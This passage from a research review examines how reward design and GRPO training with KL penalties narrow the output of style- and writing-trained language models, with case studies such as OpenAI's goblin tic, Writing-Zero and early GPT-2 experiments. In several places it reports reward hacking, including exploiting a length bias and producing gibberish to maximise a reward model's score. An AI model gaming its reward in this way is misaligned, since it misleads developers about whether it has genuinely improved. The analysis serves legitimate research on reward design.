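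Thillainathan and colleagues tested the components separately and report that both are necessary. The choice of formula is harder to assess, because the method also restricts what training can change. It starts with a library of adapters, small sets of extra weights that each make a frozen language model write like one well-documented author. For a new author, GRPO learns only how strongly to apply four of these adapters in each of the model's 32 layers, 128 numbers in total. The KL penalty is switched off. With so few numbers to adjust, the model probably cannot move far enough from its starting point to need it.

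The group also tried the same reward on a competing system, ASTRAPOP, in which GRPO changed the model's own adapter weights instead. Its style score was 0.17, about the same as AuthorMix's, but its meaning score was only 0.62. The meaning score was already 0.63 before reinforcement learning, and ASTRAPOP first converts the text into a neutral paraphrase, which can lose meaning before the rewriting starts. The joint reward failed to recover the lost meaning but did not cause the loss, so the low score may not be a sign that the 128-number limit protects meaning better than the reward does.

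Unlike the Birmingham study, *AuthorMix* includes a held-out judge, a second style model that was not used in AuthorMix's training. Thillainathan and colleagues trained this judge to match passages by one author on different topics and to separate passages by different authors on the same topic. They also replaced the meaning measure. AuthorMix had the highest combined score with both sets of measures. It scored 0.34 with the measures used in training, compared with 0.31 for the next best method, and 0.50 with the held-out measures, compared with 0.45.

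The agreement is weaker for style alone. STYLL, a method that prompts a language model with examples, scored 0.07 with the training judge, less than half of AuthorMix's score. With the held-out judge it scored highest, at 0.37 to AuthorMix's 0.35. Neutral paraphrases, which should have no particular author's style, scored 0.01 with the training judge and 0.21 with the held-out judge. So a good part of the held-out style score may come from removing the original author's style, which any plain rewrite would do.

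Human ratings did not confirm that the style reward tracks what readers notice. Three people rated each of 250 rewrites, and their ratings of style had no significant correlation with the training judge's scores (ρ = 0.10). Their ratings of meaning did correlate with the automatic measure of meaning (0.47). But the raters barely agreed with each other about style (Krippendorff's α = 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and such noisy ratings could hide a real relationship between the style reward and readers' judgements.

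### Constraints that style cannot buy off

Some requirements are better treated as pass-or-fail conditions than as scores to be traded off against writing quality. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combined a learned reward for writing quality with a check on explicit instructions such as word limits and formats. The writing reward came from a model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. A second language model checked each instruction, and an output failed if it broke any of them.

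Their method subtracts a penalty δ from every output that fails. It recalculates δ for each group, so that even the best-written failure ends up below the group's average:

δ ≥ (n × r_max + n × γ − Σr) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of outputs in the group, k is the number that failed, r_max is the highest reward among the failures, Σr is the sum of all the original rewards, and γ is a safety margin. Suppose three outputs score 8, 8 and 3, the second fails the check, and γ is 1. Then δ is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The adjusted scores are 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so the update reinforces only the first output. If every output fails, the denominator is zero and no penalty works, so the method discards the group.

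Liao and colleagues compared this with simpler rewards on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench, out of 10) | Combined instructions (ComplexBench, %) | Checkable instructions (IFEval, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Equal average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
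| Penalty, without filtering of groups | 7.34 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| Penalty, with filtering of groups | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Training on writing quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and training on the check alone made its writing worse. The writing-only model also reached the highest writing reward of any run, while its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking and conclude that the model was not genuinely improving. That seems too strong, because its WritingBench score, which a different language model assigned, also rose from 6.14 to 7.05. The writing may have improved while the model also exploited a bias towards length, unless both judges score longer answers higher regardless of quality.

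The penalty accounts for only part of the advantage over the equal average. It raised the WritingBench score from 7.13 to 7.34, and the score then rose to 7.93 with a filter that discards groups whose outputs all score high, all score low or all fail the check. On one of the other three models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the full method did slightly worse than the equal average on ComplexBench, at 52.35% against 53.91%.

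The Birmingham group's THE END rule already works much like a constraint, because few stories that break it could score well enough elsewhere to offset the penalty. A trainer could treat plot the same way, for example by requiring a content mark of at least 6 and penalising every story below it, regardless of its style score. A more Hardy-like voice could then no longer make up for a collapsing plot. But the training would also depend more heavily on the content grader, whose marks were the weakest part of the first version's reward.

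None of these ways of combining rewards compares the stories with each other, so sixteen good stories with nearly the same opening would all earn high rewards.

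## Why training settles on a few high-scoring patterns

A reward computed for one story at a time does not penalise repetition across stories, but other factors must lead a generator to particular patterns. One is maximising average reward, which a weak KL penalty does little to counter. Errors in the judge and a narrow set of prompts can add to the effect. The generator may also have learned its repeated openings during SFT. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes in a generator trained with a style judge, so the evidence comes from theory and from experiments on other tasks.

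### Repetition costs nothing

The Birmingham reward scores each story separately, so sixteen stories with the same opening can score as high as sixteen with different ones. When every story in a group opens the same way, GRPO's comparison of their scores provides no information about other openings. An opening with a 1% probability is missing from about 85% of groups of sixteen, and updates from those groups cannot directly reinforce it. Lost variety is therefore slow to return, even if the lost openings were just as good.

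### The pull towards the best pattern

Expected reward is an average, weighted by how often the generator produces each kind of story. If stories with opening A score 0.80 and stories with opening B score 0.79, using each half the time gives an average of 0.795, while always using A gives 0.80. Training therefore favours A even if the judge is perfectly accurate. Someone reading a hundred of these stories would probably accept some that score 0.01 lower for the sake of variety, but the training objective doesn't reward variety.

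Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can concentrate on one outcome even when several are equally good. They model the generator as a choice among outcomes. Each outcome has a logit, a number that the softmax function converts into a probability. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes the relative probability of outcomes i and j at the rate

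d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. The probability multiplies the advantage because a common outcome turns up in more samples and so receives more of the updates. With three openings, the effect looks like this:

| Opening | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit (p × a) |
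|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.04 | +0.024 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.04 | +0.008 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.032 |

A and B earn the same reward, but A's logit rises three times as fast because the generator already uses A three times as often. As A becomes more common, its share of the updates also grows. Even if B earned 0.85, A's logit would rise slightly faster at first, by 0.018 compared with 0.016 for B. In this model, B would overtake A later, once C became rare enough, but a real training run might end before then.

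Sinha and colleagues overstate the case for equally good outcomes when they call the collapse inevitable and the divergence exponential. If every opening earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and none of the probabilities would change. In the table, A and B move apart more and more slowly as C disappears, because their advantages shrink towards zero. The paper's abstract also gives a rule that differs from its theorem. Under the abstract's rule, the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, so A and B would keep their ratio of three to one.

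In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) reach the second result for GRPO. In their model, each probability grows in proportion to its advantage, so equally correct answers keep their relative frequencies on average. But each update uses a limited number of samples, so one batch may happen to contain too many stories with opening A. The reward does not correct this imbalance afterwards, so the ratio drifts at random. Geneticists use similar mathematics to describe how a gene variant with no advantage can take over a small population.

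These analyses disagree because they make different simplifying assumptions about the training update. A language model fits neither exactly, since all its outputs depend on the same weights. In both analyses, though, optimising expected reward does not restore the balance between outputs once it is lost.

Sinha and colleagues tested their argument on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time, even with an added bonus for randomness. In stories, a type of opening that the generator can word in many ways might similarly start with an advantage over one that needs a particular sentence.

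They also trained language models on three reasoning tasks, each with a known set of valid answers. With GRPO and a KL penalty, the models produced 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5% of the valid answers. With a version that divides each reward by how common the answer is, they produced 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%, so the models could produce many of the answers they missed under ordinary GRPO. But the results do not include the share of valid answers the models produced before training, so they do not show how much variety GRPO removed. Listing every valid answer to a small logic problem is also much easier than listing every good way to begin a story.

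### What a weak KL penalty permits

The equation above describes training on expected reward alone. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the best possible generator then has an exact formula. Write p(y) for the probability that the generator gives to story y, q(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

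p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of q(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all stories. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log(p*(y) / q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the generator. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are identical. So p* is the unique best policy, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. Z cancels when one compares two stories, A and B:

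p*(A) / p*(B) = (q(A) / q(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model uses two openings, A and B, equally often. Stories that begin with A score 0.05 higher for style and the same for everything else. Style has a weight of 0.6, so their total reward is 0.03 higher. At β = 0.035, the value in the first Birmingham version, the optimal odds of A to B are e^(0.03/0.035), or about 2.4 to 1, so B would still begin about 30% of these stories. At the revised version's β of 0.0005, the odds are e^60, or about 10^26 to 1, so B would never appear in practice.

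In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude from this formula that, at the small values of β trainers often use, a generator that settles on one pattern has solved its training problem correctly. Better optimisation would bring the generator closer to that solution rather than restore the missing variety.

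The odds above show only the direction of the pressure, because real runs stop far short of the optimum. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory setup that used a single pass through the data and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which leaves little time to approach odds of 10²⁶ to 1. Lambert's lecture slides note that training a model on its own samples also tends to keep it close to the reference model. However, many implementations average the penalty over an output's tokens instead of summing it, which makes the penalty at a given β much weaker than in the formula unless the reward is scaled the same way.

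The example also gives each opening one fixed score, but a real opening can lead to thousands of stories that vary in quality. At a very small β, the formula gives most weight to the best of those stories, so an opening with a few outstanding stories could beat one with a higher average score.

GRPO may not apply the penalty in the formula at all. Its penalty is meant to estimate KL(generator ‖ reference model), but *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that, once training has settled, it behaves essentially like the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference model ‖ generator). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for that case too:

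p(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the choice between the two openings is treated as a single decision, the formula gives odds against opening B of about 2.2 to 1 at β = 0.035 and 120 to 1 at β = 0.0005. These odds are no longer astronomical, but at the smaller β opening B still begins fewer than 1% of the stories.

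With a KL penalty, the best policy gives a non-zero probability to every output that the reference model could produce, as Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. This suggests an argument that the penalty prevents collapse, but a non-zero probability does little to guarantee variety, because no reader will ever see an opening with a probability of 10^−26.

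A larger β would preserve more of the reference model's variety, but it can also hold back an unusual opening that is much better. If the reference model uses one opening a thousand times less often than another, the formula gives them equal probability only when the rarer one earns β × log 1,000 more reward, which is about 0.24 at β = 0.035 and 0.0035 at β = 0.0005. When β is small, a tiny difference in score can therefore determine which opening takes over.

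The Birmingham group's tests of β suggest that the penalty the group finally used had little effect on the reward. In the revised version, a run with no penalty did only slightly worse than one with β at 0.0005. The group did not compare the variety of the stories from those runs.

### Equal scores preserve an old imbalance

When two openings earn exactly the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model begins nine stories with dialogue for every one that begins with a landscape. If the two openings are equally rewarded, the best policy keeps the ratio at nine to one, and lowering the penalty does not increase the share of landscapes relative to dialogue.

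GX-Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked it to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and gave the same reward for either answer. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. With the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which it had favoured before training.

The formula predicts that equal rewards would preserve the original imbalance between the answers, but the runs almost eliminated one of them. The feedback loop described by Sinha and colleagues, or the random drift described by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, could explain the difference. The experiment shows that training can narrow a model's output even when the reward contains no error, but a choice between two digits is a very simple case.

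Their experiment with creative questions had mixed results. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward, then compared several answers to each test question:

| Measure of variety | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.413 | 0.497 |
| Meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 |
| Distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 |

After training, the wording was more varied, but the meanings were more alike. The change in the number of distinct kinds of answer was well within its standard error of about 0.25. So a learned reward does not reduce every kind of variety in practice, and a study that measured only wording would have reported an increase in variety.

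### Patterns that the judge overrates

Everything so far would apply even to a perfect judge. Errors in the judge give training more patterns to settle on, because an undeserved bonus changes the update in the same way as a deserved one. If the judge scored every story with a dialect opening 0.05 too high for style, training would push towards dialect openings as strongly as it does towards opening A in the worked example.

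Random errors in the judge's scores matter less than consistent ones. Suppose the judge scores a group of sixteen equally good stories, adding a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The top story would on average score about 0.09 too high, and the update would reinforce its features. But a story with different features would probably come top in the next group, so much of this reinforcement would cancel out over many groups. If the judge consistently overrates a familiar name or a stock phrase, the updates reinforce the same feature each time.

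Liu and colleagues chose GTE-large partly because it was less likely than the other candidates to give high scores to passages by different authors, a mistake they argued could enable reward hacking. This criterion is sensible, but the comparison used passages from novels. A generator in training produces many stories and learns from those that score best, so it can find scoring errors that are rare in ordinary prose and make them common.

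Repetition is more likely when the judge overrates something specific, such as a narrator introducing himself in a particular way, than when it overrates something general, such as semicolons. The reward rises whether the generator has learned better style or found an error in the judge, so the reward curve alone cannot show which has happened.

### Why openings may be especially vulnerable

A pattern spreads more easily if it suits many prompts. In the revised Birmingham study, each generator learned from one book: *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *A Tale of Two Cities* or *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. All the prompts shared one format. A twist that works for only one plot can earn reward on about 45 training prompts, but an opening in Huck's voice that mentions no events could earn reward on all 1,800.

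The generator uses the same weights for every prompt, which would help such an opening spread. Training on a story about a lighthouse changes the weights that also produce a story about a riverboat. The two prompts have the same format and ask for the same author, so making an opening more likely for one story probably makes it more likely for the other. This is an inference from how language models work, and no experiment has tested it in a style-trained generator.

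The effect seems likely at the start of a story for two reasons, though these are also inferences. An opening usually depends less on the plot than later scenes do. It also influences everything after it, because the generator predicts each token from the text so far. If a strong first line in dialect makes the next thousand words more like Twain, the whole story's higher score reinforces that line.

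GRPO's sampling also makes openings easier to compare. All sixteen stories in a group start from the same prompt. By the five-hundredth word, each story has its own characters and events, so the group usually contains only one example of what to write next in that situation. Training therefore provides repeated evidence about how to begin, but much less about any particular later choice.

A KL penalty is summed over the tokens of a story, so it also stays small when only the opening changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this property in a proof about reasoning models whose reward comes from agreement among their own answers. The penalty for changing a fixed fraction of the reasoning grows at least in proportion to its length, but a model can collapse by changing only the short final answer, which adds little penalty. By analogy, a generator could reuse a twenty-word opening across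 stories and then write the rest of each story much as the reference model would.

This explanation is weakened by the fact that the style judge scores the whole story, and a thirty-word opening is only 2% of a 1,500-word text. Unless the judge gives the beginning extra weight, which nobody has tested, an opening would have to raise the score mainly by influencing the text that follows.

Liu and colleagues' explanation implies that a larger set of plots would reduce repetition. It would probably reduce repeated plot steps but might do less for repeated openings, because a first line that suits any plot would keep its advantage even with 5,000 plots, as long as the format and target book stayed the same.

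### Whether SFT caused the repetition

Repeated openings might also come from the SFT data, before the style reward has any effect on the generator's weights. SFT trains the generator to match the distribution of its examples. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard proof that this is equivalent to minimising KL(examples ‖ generator). This divergence rises steeply when the generator gives almost no probability to an opening that is common in the examples, so SFT strongly favours keeping every common kind. But if the examples contain only three kinds, SFT does not train the generator to produce a fourth.

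The SFT data for the revised Birmingham version could be narrow, like the first version's, because it also came from one model writing many stories for 50 plots. GPT-oss-120B wrote 80,000 stories, an average of 1,600 per plot. The group then had the model write imitations of each target book and used the style judge to filter all the stories. If the judge overrated an opening, this filtering could have made that opening more common before reinforcement learning began.

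Research on other models suggests that reinforcement learning reduces variety more than SFT does. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which variety was maintained during SFT but dropped notably after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because that study examined the stages separately, it is more informative than comparisons between a raw model and a finished chatbot. But its result depends on the SFT data, and examples written by one language model for 50 plots may be less varied than the data Kirk and colleagues used.

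SFT and reinforcement learning could both contribute to repetition. Suppose that after SFT, the generator opens 60% of its stories with dialogue. If those stories also score slightly higher, reinforcement learning could raise the share to 95%. The SFT data would have made dialogue the most common opening, and training on the reward would then have nearly eliminated the others.

To find the source of the repetition, the reference model and the finished generator should each write the same number of stories for the same prompts under the same sampling settings. SFT is the likely cause if the reference model already repeats its openings as often as the generator does, and reinforcement learning is the likely cause if only the generator repeats them. The SFT examples should be analysed in the same way to show whether the reference model copied its habits from them.

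This test should use new plots. The ten test plots in the revised study were not used in reinforcement learning, but they came from the 50 that the group had used for SFT. Liu and colleagues have published their datasets and trained models, so other researchers could do much of this work without repeating the training.

Another training run could separate the effect of the reward from random drift. It would start from the same reference model but shuffle the rewards among the sixteen stories in each group, so that no opening had a consistent advantage. Any narrowing would then have to come from the training process itself.

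## Cases in which rewards for style or writing quality produced repeated patterns

Liu and colleagues warned that their generators might repeat openings but did not count the repeats. The evidence that a reward for writing can create a repeated pattern comes from other systems, mainly a commercial chat model, a Chinese writing model and OpenAI's early experiments with GPT-2. A recent study of machine-written poems gives a baseline for how much current models repeat themselves without being trained with a style judge.

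### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

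The company did not find this especially alarming until a larger increase came with GPT-5.4. It then found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an option that gave the model standing instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By those figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

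A model told to be playful might mention goblins anyway, so that concentration does not show that training was responsible. OpenAI found better evidence in the rewards by comparing outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores on average to the outputs with either word.

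Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both more goblins and higher scores. But those outputs differ in more than one word, so a response with a goblin may also be funnier, and the reward may have been for the humour. Replacing each goblin with a plainer word and scoring the text again would separate the two effects, but OpenAI does not report such a test. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was.

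The word may spread in much the same way whichever explanation is right. An update like GRPO's raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring output, so a word that merely accompanies rewarded humour becomes more common too.

OpenAI applied this reward in training only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if the rate with the instructions doubled from 1 in 50 responses to 1 in 25, the rate without them would also roughly double, perhaps from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000. Of the available observations, this comes closest to the earlier suggestion that a rewarded opening could spread between prompts because the generator uses the same weights for all of them.

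OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded outputs contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as SFT examples, which makes the tic even more likely. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

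With this loop, a habit can outlast the reward that created it, because SFT trains the model to copy whatever is in the examples. The Birmingham pipeline has only part of the loop, because the group did not use the trained generators' stories for another round of SFT.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking used these words less after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

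OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. It does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

The results of these fixes are hard to interpret. The fall in GPT-5.4's mentions reflects users no longer sending a playful prompt, so it does not show the effect of removing the reward from training. The rise in GPT-5.5 could have come from the SFT data, the same reward during its own reinforcement learning, or both. A model trained without either would be a better test, but OpenAI's account does not include one.

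The account is also a developer's description of its own product, and it concerns individual words used by a chat assistant. It shows that rewarding a way of writing can favour an incidental detail, but it includes no test of whether a style judge similarly favours particular openings or plots in stories.

### Explanations that nobody asked for

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write. The first used GRPO with a scalar reward model, which was trained on about 200,000 human preferences and gives each text a single score.

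The second used a pairwise reward model, a language model that compares two texts, writes a critique and scores each from 0 to 10. The training algorithm, BRPO, picks a random text from each group as the reference. Every text that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1.

The scalar-trained model wrote longer responses and added much more explanation of how well it had met the request:

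| Training | Mean length | Mean length of added explanation | Explanation as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Pairwise reward with BRPO | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| SFT only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The shares in the last column assume that the total length includes the explanation. Jia and colleagues do not state a unit, and they used mainly Chinese data, so the figures may be tokens or characters and should not be read as English words. The scalar-trained model's responses were 580 units longer than the pairwise-trained model's. If the total does include the explanation, the added explanations account for 359 of those units, and the rest of the text was also about 18% longer.

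The comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the reward. Under GRPO, a text that beats the others by a wide margin gets a larger advantage than one that barely beats them, whereas BRPO treats all wins alike. If the scalar model gave a large bonus for explanations, GRPO would have reinforced them more strongly than BRPO would have with the same scores. Running BRPO on the scalar model's scores would show how much of the difference comes from the reward.

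The table also has no row for the Qwen model before training, so it doesn't show whether the scalar reward added explanations, the pairwise reward removed them, or both. An average doesn't show how common explanations were either, because a few very long ones could produce the same figure as many shorter ones.

The published samples suggest that the pairwise reward made the model less likely to explain its writing but did not eliminate these explanations. The samples come from a second pair of models, which had SFT before reinforcement learning. Across the three sample prompts, the scalar-trained model explained its writing every time and the pairwise-trained model did so twice. When asked for a farewell card to a cat after fifteen years together, the scalar-trained model wrote four cards and explained the design, while the pairwise-trained model wrote one card and added a five-point explanation.

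The scalar reward model matched human preferences on 64.7% of pairs of cultural and creative texts, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise model. But some outputs from the model trained on the scalar model's scores turned into largely unreadable gibberish. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of texts is therefore a poor guide to what a generator will produce when trained to maximise its score.

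Two other evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders. WritingBench, a public benchmark, gave the scalar-trained model 8.87 and the pairwise-trained model 8.29. An in-house evaluator gave the scalar-trained model 2.83 and the pairwise-trained model 3.84. The in-house result fits the reports of gibberish better, but that evaluator was not an independent check, because it was trained on human judgements of responses to the same test prompts.

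Human readers compared only the models that had SFT first. On 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise-trained model 28 times and the scalar-trained model 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports similar patterns in stories. While training a model for creative writing, its method added a penalty at step 10 for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and another at step 15 for stray foreign characters and broken phrases. It also penalised stories that continued past a natural ending with repeated epilogues, which resemble the added explanations in *Writing-Zero*. The first two penalties came early, so training may have produced those flaws quickly, or the model may already have had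 them.

Repetition can also increase within individual stories. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after one kind of training on judged scores.

### GPT-2, smiles and wedding parties

Researchers at OpenAI trained models on learned style rewards several years before GRPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue short book excerpts for 24 tokens. People chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations for one task, and the most vividly descriptive for the other. About 5,000 choices per task were enough to train a useful reward model.

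The group adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence from the original model near 10 for the happy continuations and 6 for the descriptive ones. With divergence limited in this way, training on the learned style reward produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive task.

The output may still have narrowed. In one published example, three characters walk up to a police station counter. Someone smiles at them in all three randomly chosen continuations from the model trained to write happy text, but in none from the original model. A smile is a reasonable response to a request for happy text, so this narrowing would not be reward exploitation. But these continuations all come from one excerpt, and Ziegler and colleagues did not measure how often the smiles recurred.

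Removing the KL penalty had much worse effects. Here the reward came from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Two samples for the same excerpt both began with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Liu and colleagues were concerned about near-identical openings like these, but these are also obviously bad writing.

The divergence limits help to explain the difference. A limit of 10 would let a generator always use one of ten equally likely openings, a divergence of 2.3, but not a one-in-a-million opening, a divergence of 13.8. It would therefore prevent most gibberish but still allow every story to begin in the same ordinary way.

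A programming error in Ziegler and colleagues' project reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people had rated lowest. The same error reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text. People had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote only those, even when the excerpt was innocent. The paper gives no counts, but such a specific result is hard to explain without the reversed reward.

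The group measured repetition most carefully in a separate set of experiments on summaries. People chose the best of four summaries, and GPT-2 trained on a reward model of their choices. The table shows how often each model began its summary by copying the first three words of the source:

| Training | News articles | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.6% | 28.3% |
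| SFT only | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| Human-written summaries | 5.1% | 0.6% |

Reinforcement learning made summaries much more likely to open with copied text, though the first words still differed between articles. The reward for copying was partly deserved, because copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 6 of 30 before any extra training. The instructions did not tell raters to penalise copying, and the researchers also suspect that some raters used it as a quick check for accuracy.

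On news articles, the share of copied openings rose by 67 percentage points without SFT but by only 7 points after it. SFT on human-written summaries seems to have made the model much less likely to settle on copying. The Birmingham generators also had SFT before reinforcement learning, but SFT on stories written by another language model may offer less protection, particularly if those stories already share a few kinds of opening.

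An anecdote from the same period is closer to creative writing. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, attributes it to Paul Christiano, who worked on the GPT-2 experiments. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment, and every story it continued eventually ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

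The reward model may have been more confident that weddings were positive than other happy events. If so, moving any story towards a wedding would have raised its score. This is plausible, but the post contains no scores, samples or counts from that model. OpenAI had tested it only on prompts from fiction. The continuations in the 2019 paper were only 24 tokens long, so the anecdote probably concerns a different run.

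*Mysteries of mode collapse* also shows the risk of guessing causes from repetitive text. Most of its examples come from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave almost the same answer each time to questions such as "are bugs real?" The author attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had trained the model with a different method.

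### Repetition without a style judge

Language models often repeat themselves even without a style judge, so repeated openings in a style-trained generator would not be enough to show that its judge caused them. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, measured this repetition in 1.13 million English poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination. Each of 16 open-weight models then wrote a poem for every prompt.

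Some openings were very common. Models in the Ministral family began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS began 7.9% of its poems with "in the hush". The models also repeated titles, although the instructions asked for only the poem. Eleven models produced a total of 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

Individual words were even more common. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words were characteristic of one model or family. GPT-OSS used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Gemma models used "plea" in between 26% and 53%, while no other model used it in more than 2%. A check for a fixed list of clichés could therefore miss patterns specific to one model.

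These results weaken the idea that a small set of plots is enough to explain repeated openings. The poetry models had 3,720 combinations of form and topic and still reused the same phrases. Poetry has its own conventions, though, and a model may rely less on stock phrases in a 1,500-word story.

The GPT-OSS results are also a reason to examine the Birmingham SFT data. The poems came from the 20-billion-parameter version, and a larger version wrote the SFT stories for the revised study. If the larger model's prose has similar patterns, the generators could have learned them from those stories before the style reward had any effect.

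The study's comparison between the models and human poets is less secure. Counting each word once per poem, the most common 1% of content words accounted for between 46.3% and 61.5% of word occurrences in the models' poems, compared with 24.9% in a collection of published human poems. But the human collection has 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection usually contains more rare words, so the top 1% is a longer list that covers more of the text. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge the difference in size. Comparing equal numbers of poems would show how much it matters.

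None of the sixteen models was trained with a style judge for this study, but all had been instruction-tuned, which may have involved other rewards. Their poems are therefore a baseline for current models in general, not for models trained without any reward. Measuring the effect of a style reward on a generator still requires comparing its rate of repeated patterns with the rate in its own reference model.

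### Which cases give the best evidence about cause

The goblin case provides slightly stronger evidence than the others. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task to check whether the reward favoured the pattern, and it also saw the pattern increase during training. The other cases lack at least one of these observations. The main weakness of the goblin case is that OpenAI did not do a second training run without the reward. Outsiders also cannot check the internal data.

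The GPT-2 experiments come second. The summarisation results show how much the model changed from a known starting point, and the reversed reward shows how completely a reward can determine what a model writes about. But Ziegler and colleagues did not measure how much their reward model favoured copying over equally accurate summaries in new words. Copying from a source also resembles a repeated story opening less than a verbal tic does.

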